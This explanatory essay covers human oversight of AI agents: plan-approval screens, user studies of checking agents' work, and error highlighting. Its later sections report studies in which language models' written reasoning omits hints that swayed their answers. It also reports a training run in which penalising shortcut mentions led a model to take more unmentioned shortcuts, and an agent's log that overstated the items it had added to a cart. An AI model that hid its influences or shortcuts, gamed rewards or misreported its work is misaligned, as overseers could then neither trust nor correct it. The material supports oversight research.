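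Losing advice differs from getting bad advice because a driver whose tips have stopped knows it is time to think, while a wrong tip looks just like a right one. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri recommend broad advice for people who supervise algorithms. They show that it can leave people better able to manage alone, which a supervisor needs, but not that it helps anyone notice an algorithm's mistake.

Broad advice should help people when conditions change after the adviser calculates its tip, but not when the adviser chooses the wrong plan. If traffic gets worse, a player who follows the tip "charge 60%" will be stranded, while one told to cover the next two stretches can read the new traffic range and charge 75%. If the adviser is wrong to combine the two stretches at all, the broad tip is wrong too. In the earlier example with 40-minute stretches, following it would waste 26 minutes, and the player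 would have to compare both plans to notice the loss.

How often exact advice has to fit the situation depends on how well people can act on a broad aim. Assume that broad advice keeps its score when conditions change and that outdated exact advice scores 0.5. (Both assumptions are guesses.) If q is the share of cases in which the exact advice still fits, the second experiment's scores put exact advice ahead when:

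0.98q + 0.5(1 − q) > 0.92

This requires q above 0.875. With the first experiment's scores of 0.95 and 0.65, exact advice does better whenever it fits more than a third of the time. People in that experiment were much worse at turning the broad tip into a number, so they would have done better even with fairly unreliable numbers.

The car game could test this directly if the tips stayed on screen after the traffic had changed. One group of players would see "charge 60%", a second would see "charge enough for this segment and the next", and a third would see "charge 60%, to cover this segment and the next". The third group could compare the number with its purpose and see that 60% was now too low. If they ran out of charge as often as players who saw only the number, then seeing the purpose would not have been enough to make them check.

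## Approving an AI agent's plan before it acts

A driver who reads "charge 60%" still has to stop and plug in the car, and may notice on the way that 60% looks too low. An AI agent would do the charging itself, and the person would only approve, correct or stop it. Because a wrong step may already have cost money by the time anyone looks, what the person sees before the agent acts matters a great deal.

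### Where a person can step in

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a television repair for six tomorrow evening. A language model writes a plan, perhaps to find a repair service, book a visit and report the reservation number. For each step, the model picks an action from a list and fills in details such as the brand and the time. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result before the model moves on to the next step.

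*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time. The agent must get their approval before taking any action it can't reverse, and it finishes with a summary and an answer.

Beretta and Rinzivillo point out that explanations given before an agent acts may overload people, those given while it works break people's concentration, and those given afterwards come too late to prevent harm.

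Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, a theoretical commentary, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that agents can revise their steps as results come in, so nobody can inspect every step in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because people miss too many errors when they review only the output.

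### Plans that looked right

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 online participants use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could rewrite, add, delete or split the steps of the agent's plan, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. About half of each group also supervised the agent as it worked, and could let each action proceed, comment on it or choose a different one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

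The agent's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The trust figures below combine the two groups that could not edit the plans, 127 people in all.

| Task | The agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Right result, agent alone | Right result, person could edit the plan and supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
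| exchange currency | flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| pay a credit card bill | flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| book a television repair | flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| set alarms | sound | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| book flights | sound | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| plan a trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the sound ones. He and colleagues suspect that the clear, numbered steps made the flawed plans look plausible. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

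Some of this trust was more reasonable than it seems. The study counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, but the agent usually got the right result anyway.

The currency request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan always failed because it put both transactions in one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the flaw, since both transactions were there. To catch it, people had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions, much as Kieras and Bovair's participants had to know how the parts of the control panel were connected. Few people split the step, which would have fixed the plan.

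People also made good plans worse. The agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time on its own, but only 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not supervise the actions. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% for the agent alone and 56% when people could both edit and supervise, a difference well within chance. Editing plans made the work more demanding and frustrating, and left people less confident in the plans.

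Supervising the actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Overall, 235 of 717 attempts with a top-rated plan still produced the wrong result. In most of these, the agent entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the plan. Current agents make far fewer of them, but the flaws that remain in their plans may be harder to spot.

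### Checking an agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of people checking Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the right answer.

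The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text linked to evidence, and a specification. The specification listed what the request required and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. However, the tasks differed between the types of summary, and people took longest with the specification. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

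A specification resembles goal-anchored advice because it breaks the user's goal into parts and sets each part beside the evidence. The third study was a fairer test of specifications. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw the ordinary log of the agent's actions for four answers, and the log with a specification and links to the evidence for the other four.

They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the log alone and 77% with the specification. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small improvement came entirely from accepting more right answers. They found errors faster with the specification (230 seconds on average, compared with 271), but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

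The ticks on the checklist may have caused this extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent wrongly reported meeting it. It was as if the haloperidol label had said "for gout", with a tick confirming that the drug treats gout. With only 12 people, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the specification.

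### Checks that could not reveal the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden fault but still passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and participants could reread the requirements at any time.

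They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the compulsory check, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the hidden fault was that it ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge could not reveal it.

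In 35 cases, people ran a test or otherwise produced evidence that could reveal the fault, and they fixed 26 of those faults. They fixed only two of the other 36. The people who thought of a good test were probably better programmers, so giving everyone the same test might help less than these figures suggest. In five cases, people had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, so a useful test has to come with the expected result, such as a total of zero.

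After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions were faulty. They fixed 51% of hidden faults in the second set of tasks, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before but chose them better, though practice may explain some of the improvement. An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between (these 11 cases came from just six people).

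Participants in a laboratory may expect to be tricked, and at least one of these participants did after seeing the first results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI systems in real work.

### Marking the words that may be wrong

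An adviser could point out which parts of an instruction might be wrong, instead of stating its purpose. *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2024) describes a system called HEAR that does this for people finding their way through simulated homes. One model generates directions from the intended route, such as "Walk past the couch and turn right". In a sample of 40 sets of directions, about two-thirds contained an error, such as a wrong turn or a sentence describing a path that didn't exist.

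A second model receives pictures from the intended route and the directions with one phrase marked, and estimates the probability that the phrase is wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained it on directions written by people, paired with copies in which they had introduced errors, such as changing "left" to "right". HEAR highlights phrases whose probability of being wrong is above a threshold, up to three in each set of directions.

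A third model estimates whether a doubtful phrase needs replacing or deleting. HEAR then ranks the possible corrections, in effect, like this:

Score of a replacement = P(the phrase needs replacing) × P(the new phrase fits the route)

Score of deleting the phrase = 1 − P(the phrase needs replacing)

Suppose "turn right" has a 70% chance of needing replacement. If "turn left" has an 80% chance of fitting the route, it scores 0.56. Deleting the phrase scores 0.30, and "go straight", with a 20% chance of fitting, scores 0.14. "Turn left" therefore comes first. (These numbers are invented.)

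At first, users see only the highlights. Clicking on one opens a menu with the three best corrections, and choosing a correction changes the directions. Users can also press a "Check" button to find out whether they have reached the destination.

Zhao and colleagues tested five versions with 80 people, who made 90 attempts with each version. In two of the versions, the researchers marked the errors themselves to show what a near-perfect detector could achieve.

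| The directions came with | Reached the destination | Average distance from it at the end | Average uses of "Check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a general warning that they might be wrong | 68.9% | 6.6 m | 2.9 |
| HEAR's highlights | 75.6% | 4.7 m | 3.4 |
| HEAR's highlights and corrections | 77.8% | 4.6 m | 4.1 |
| the researchers' highlights | 81.1% | 3.4 m | 3.5 |
| the researchers' highlights and corrections | 87.8% | 2.7 m | 3.6 |

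Zhao and colleagues report that HEAR raised the success rate by 13% in relative terms, from 62 of 90 attempts to 70. Only the versions the researchers marked did reliably better than the general warning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate highlights help, but weaker evidence that highlights as accurate as HEAR's do. People who had HEAR's corrections also pressed "Check" more often. The researchers think that specific alternatives encouraged them to keep trying, but few real tasks have a button that confirms success.

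HEAR could also mislead people. In one case, it marked a correct phrase as doubtful and suggested deleting it. The two mistakes seemed to confirm each other, and the person made the wrong decision. The car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study were similarly reassured when two verdicts from the same model agreed.

Suppose someone has turned right when they should have turned left and is now standing in a kitchen. HEAR might flag "turn right" as a possible error and suggest "turn left". If the instructions stated a purpose, such as "to reach the bedroom at the end of the hallway", the person would know that they hadn't arrived and should look for a hallway. Whether HEAR or a stated purpose is more useful depends on what went wrong.

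| Problem | Highlights and corrections | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HEAR marks the wrong turn | show where to go back to and what to try | shows that the person hasn't arrived |
| HEAR misses the wrong turn | may make the turn look safe | can still reveal the mistake |
| a locked door blocks the right route | offer no help, because the directions match the route | suggests looking for another way |
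| the adviser chose the wrong destination | offer no help, for the same reason | reveals the mistake only to someone who knows where they should be going |

An adviser could give both highlights and a stated purpose. HEAR's directions often gave part of the purpose because they ended with a place to stop, such as "stop in the bedroom", so the experiment can't show how highlights compare with a stated purpose. Unlike most agents, HEAR also has an error detector with access to the right route, and only the wording is in doubt. If an agent's whole plan is wrong, a detector has no correct plan to compare it with.

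### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers measure reliance with a two-step method, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Answering first might also protect people from wrong advice.

Buçinca and Malaya tested three designs for making people think. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrates. In one design they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to ask for it.

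When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people using these designs followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who saw ordinary explanations at once followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. But people with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the designs undid only part of the harm. Overall performance was no better, and people found the designs more complex. The three designs did not differ reliably from one another, so these figures don't show how much answering first helped by itself.

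*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record their own first.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. They took no longer overall but found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which is worrying because a colleague might have settled who was right. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its findings from the start did only slightly better because they also followed its mistakes.

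Answering first probably helps most when the first judgement is good. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis controlled for which answers were correct, so people were harder to persuade when they were confident, even if they were wrong.

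Someone who has to write a whole plan before seeing the agent's has little use for the agent. They could instead write down only what a good result must include, though nobody has tested this version. For the aquarium, that might be "real prices for two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old". An estimated price would then conflict with a requirement the person wrote before the agent could influence them.

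### Rules for a screen that asks for approval

These studies suggest rules for what to show a person who has to approve an agent's plan, but the evidence is much stronger for some rules than for others.

| Rule | Most relevant result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user's goal, in the user's own words, beside each step | a list of requirements made checking faster but caught no more errors | inference |
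| State what the person would see if the step had failed | people fixed 26 of 35 faults when they had revealing evidence, and two of 36 otherwise | inference |
| Keep reasons short | RoboLeader's brief reason cut acceptance of wrong advice, and an extra detail undid most of the gain | direct tests, but on single recommendations rather than agents' plans |
| Flag doubtful steps | accurate highlights raised navigation success from 69% to 81% | direct test, for accurate highlights |
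| Make another route easy to take | adding accurate corrections raised success further, to 88% | direct test of highlights and corrections together; the extra gain could be chance |

The agent should show the goal in the user's own words because a summary can hide a misunderstanding. If the agent reads "sell 5,000 dollars" as "sell 5,000 euros" and shows that as the goal, the step will match the goal even though both are wrong. Similarly, when a doctor mistakes an infected joint for gout and orders allopurinol "for gout", the drug matches the stated purpose even though the diagnosis is wrong.

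He and colleagues showed the request at the top of the planning screen, but it didn't protect people. Putting the relevant words from the request beside each step would save people from searching for them, but might not be enough. Any tick box should stay empty until the person has checked the step. People also need to be able to edit the goal, because several of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what was available.

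A sign of failure can help a person catch mistakes that the goal doesn't reveal. For the currency exchange, it could be "if this has failed, your bank will show only one transaction". The person could check that without knowing how the agent turns steps into actions. The sign should be somewhere other than the agent's log. One Magentic-UI user read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two. If the agent can't reverse a payment, the person needs to see a preview or trial run first, because a sign that appears after the payment comes too late.

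Short reasons work best when users can still get to the details. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study liked the full log least but ranked it the most helpful for checking answers. A short reason also needs to be true, but an agent's stated reason may not be what led to the step.

Flags have to be selective, unlike the warnings that Li and colleagues' chatbot put in every answer. But people may then stop checking the steps that aren't flagged.

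People need to be able to suggest an alternative to a step, not just accept or reject it. Some Magentic-UI users wanted to do this when prompted for approval. But people can also turn a good plan into a bad one, as the alarm task showed. The screen should show them which alarms their changes would produce before the agent sets any, and let them undo those changes.

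## Model-written reasons as evidence for an overseer

When an approval screen shows a short reason beside each step, that reason usually comes from the system that chose the step. The overseer has to decide how much to trust the reason.

An agent might propose a hotel for a conference "to keep you within walking distance of the venue". The reason is wrong if the hotel is ten kilometres away. It is incomplete if the hotel is close but the agent left out that the booking is non-refundable. It is unfaithful if the agent picked the first hotel in the search results without checking the distance, even if that hotel is next door to the venue.

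An overseer can catch the wrong reason by checking a map. They can catch the incomplete reason only if they think of refunds themselves. The unfaithful reason is harder to catch because the hotel really is close. Someone would have to test the agent, perhaps by putting a distant hotel at the top of the list to see whether the agent still picks it.

The unfaithful reason starts to matter over hundreds of bookings, because the person will expect the agent to keep choosing nearby hotels, but eventually the first result will be far away.

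### How often stated reasoning leaves out an influence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether that reasoning is faithful, researchers introduce something that could sway the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer. The hints attributed the wrong answer to sources such as a Stanford professor, the model's own earlier answer, or a leaked answer key.

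The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. In 69.7% of these cases, another AI model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models and was not strongly linked to model size.

An earlier study found that models acknowledged hints much less often, 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher figure doesn't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

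These rates are rough. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall, and for the professor hint the two methods gave 54% and 97%. Some switches may not have been caused by the hint. The hint about an earlier choice had the lowest acknowledgement rate (36%), but only 650 of about 6,000 answers changed with that hint. If a model would have switched to that answer anyway, it was right not to mention the hint.

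*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis, is more relevant to approval screens because it separates the reasoning from the final answer. It uses keywords to find mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer.

| Hint mentioned in the reasoning? | Hint mentioned in the answer? | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 32.4% |
| yes | no | 55.4% |
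| no | yes | 0.5% |
| no | no | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the answers therefore left out the hint. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned it in 819 answers, although the hint appeared in its reasoning 93% of the time. These figures are also approximate, because keywords such as "source" and "consistent" can turn up for unrelated reasons. Still, a person who sees only the final explanation will probably miss a lot that is in the reasoning.

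An omission isn't a reliable sign of bad advice, though, because right answers can also come with incomplete reasons. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it isn't completely faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues that on hard tasks a model has to write out long chains of thought, which gives a reader a chance to spot bad behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, finds that most leading models are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. This may not last, because *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring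 possible are weakening.

### Google's training accident

An unwelcome reason can be the most useful one to an overseer. If the aquarium agent writes "I couldn't find the child's price, so I estimated it", the overseer knows what to fix. If training punishes such admissions, the agent may keep estimating prices but stop saying so.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

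During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

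Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, in which the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. But the evidence comes from a small run, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model.

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose a shortcut earns three points more than an honest attempt, and getting caught carries a five-point penalty. Suppose also that a grader who can read the reasoning catches 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions and 20% of those it doesn't.

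| What the grader can detect | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of mentioned shortcuts, 20% of others | 0 | −1.5 | +2 |
| 20% of all shortcuts, from the work alone | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 70% of all shortcuts, from the work alone | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, training rewards unmentioned shortcuts more than honest work. In the second row, the grader cannot see the reasoning, so the model gains nothing by not mentioning a shortcut there, but taking one is still rewarded more than honest work. Honesty gets the highest reward only when the grader inspects the work better.

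Overseers can create the same incentive if a company trains its agents on their decisions. If a reviewer rejects an estimate when the agent admits a flaw in it, but approves the same estimate when the agent doesn't, training rewards the agent for staying silent. Reviewers should still use a candid reason to stop a bad step. But training on that decision is risky, because even a fair penalty will fall mostly on the agents that admitted their faults. It is safer to base the penalty on faults that someone could have found in the work itself.

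Keeping the reasoning away from the grader may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible threats. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so a habit it learns in the answer could spread to the reasoning. Young also cites an experiment in which training made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

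### Human judges with debates and critiques

An overseer given a one-sided reason can ask for an argument for the other side. In AI debate, two systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. The MIT Solve researchers suggested something similar for screening proposals.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Recording their first opinions kept judges who already knew the answer from counting as successes for debate. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, that difference is no evidence of a benefit. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more reliable, but overall the judges still got more than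 two in five answers wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already held strong views. The study compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges modelled on particular kinds of people were right 78.5%.

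An adviser that is right half the time makes it easier to tell judgement from compliance. Someone who accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 30% of wrong advice would score 60% with this adviser. With one that is right 80% of the time, they would score 78%, although their judgement is no better. Anyone who simply agrees with the half-right adviser would score 50%.

Debate accuracy isn't split into right and wrong advice, since one side always argues for the right answer. An agent asking for approval usually argues for one plan, and nobody may be arguing against it. The used-car and Magentic-UI experiments tested one-sided reasons like this and measured the results separately for right and wrong advice. In both, the reasons helped people accept right advice but made little or no difference to how much wrong advice they caught.

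People may also stop looking for problems once they have seen an answer that is probably right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgments with an AI they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving such people meaningful help is hard.

An AI critic could look for problems instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also sometimes invented problems, which can matter a lot when most of the work is sound.

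In an invented example, 80 of 100 pieces of work are right, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. That makes 16 justified objections and 24 mistaken ones. A person who rejects everything the critic objects to and accepts the rest will judge 72 pieces correctly, fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting everything. The critic is useful if it points to the location of each alleged flaw and the person looks there before deciding.

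Debate may also become less reliable as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### How much a reason should raise confidence

A reason is evidence for a piece of advice only if it appears more often with right advice than with wrong advice. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

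P(right, given the evidence) = P(right) × P(evidence if right) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose an agent's advice is right with probability 0.8, and the agent gives a plausible rationale with 95% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 760 right ones and 160 wrong ones come with a plausible rationale. The probability that advice with a plausible rationale is right is therefore 760 ÷ 920, or 0.83.

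Now suppose the overseer checks whether the step would achieve the stated goal, regardless of how plausible the rationale sounds. Right advice passes this check 95% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time. Then 760 right and 60 wrong pieces of advice pass, so advice that passes has a 760 ÷ 820, or 0.93, chance of being right.

| What the overseer finds | How often, if right | How often, if wrong | Chance the advice is right |
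|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | – | – | 0.80 |
| a plausible rationale | 95% | 80% | 0.83 |
| no plausible rationale | 5% | 20% | 0.50 |
| the step passes the check | 95% | 30% | 0.93 |
| the step fails the check | 5% | 70% | 0.22 |

An overseer who accepts whatever passes the check approves 60 pieces of wrong advice, compared with 160 if they accept whatever sounds plausible. Either way, they reject 40 pieces of right advice.

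Whether 0.93 is high enough depends on the stakes. If a mistake does h times as much harm as a right step does good, approving is worthwhile on average only when the odds that the step is right exceed h to 1. Those odds are 4 to 1 at the start, 4.75 to 1 with a plausible rationale, and about 12.7 to 1 after a passed check. A payment that would do 20 times as much harm if wrong as good if right therefore needs more checking even after it passes that check.

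The overseer has to make the check independently. If the agent reports that its own step has passed, wrong advice may pass nearly as often as right advice, and the result is then little better as evidence than the plausible rationale was. Magentic-UI's green ticks had this problem.

### A policy for imperfect reasons

These figures suggest that an overseer should treat a stated goal as a claim to check rather than as support for the advice. The overseer first compares the goal with the original request, then the advised step with the goal. If they can make neither comparison, the stated goal should hardly change their confidence in the advice.

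A mismatch between the goal and the step is a reason to stop, as it is for a pharmacist who reads "haloperidol, for gout". But the overseer doesn't have to reject the advice, since in the illustration 22% of the advice that fails the check is right.

In the burger kitchen, for example, the best tip looked wrong, and a player who stopped to ask for the rest of the plan might have kept it. Some people at the phaser panel also skipped a step that they wrongly thought was pointless. The policy works badly for overseers who often misjudge what a step will do, and a preview or trial run would help them more than another reason.

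One wrong step doesn't make the goal wrong. In the currency exchange, the user still wanted both transactions, so the overseer should separate the faulty step from the goal and keep the goal. In the illustration, the check stops 180 pieces of advice, of which 140 are wrong and 40 are right. Using the recovery rates from the small model at the start, 144 of these cases end well if the person keeps a useful goal (r = 0.8), compared with 108 if the person has to start again without one (r = 0.6).

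A mistaken goal is more dangerous because it can make a harmful step look right. Advice to take allopurinol "for gout" passes a check of whether the drug suits the stated goal, even when the patient actually has an infected joint. The next table assumes that advice with a mistaken goal passes this check 95% of the time, as correct advice does. It adds a second check, which compares the goal with the original request or the patient's records. We assume that correct goals pass the second check 95% of the time and mistaken ones 30%, and that the two checks fail independently.

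| Checks | Share of wrong advice with a mistaken goal | Right advice stopped, per 1,000 pieces | Wrong advice approved, per 1,000 pieces | Chance that approved advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step against goal | none | 40 | 60 | 0.93 |
| step against goal | half | 40 | 125 | 0.86 |
| step against goal | all | 40 | 190 | 0.80 |
| goal against request, and step against goal | half | 78 | 57 | 0.93 |

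If every error involves a mistaken goal, checking the step against the goal doesn't help the overseer detect errors. Adding the other check restores the 0.93, but the overseer then stops nearly twice as much correct advice. The added check is probably worthwhile for a payment or a prescription, but probably not for setting an alarm.

The added check also has to use something other than the agent's own summary of the request. If the doctor's diagnosis is wrong, even checking the original order won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to examine the joint.
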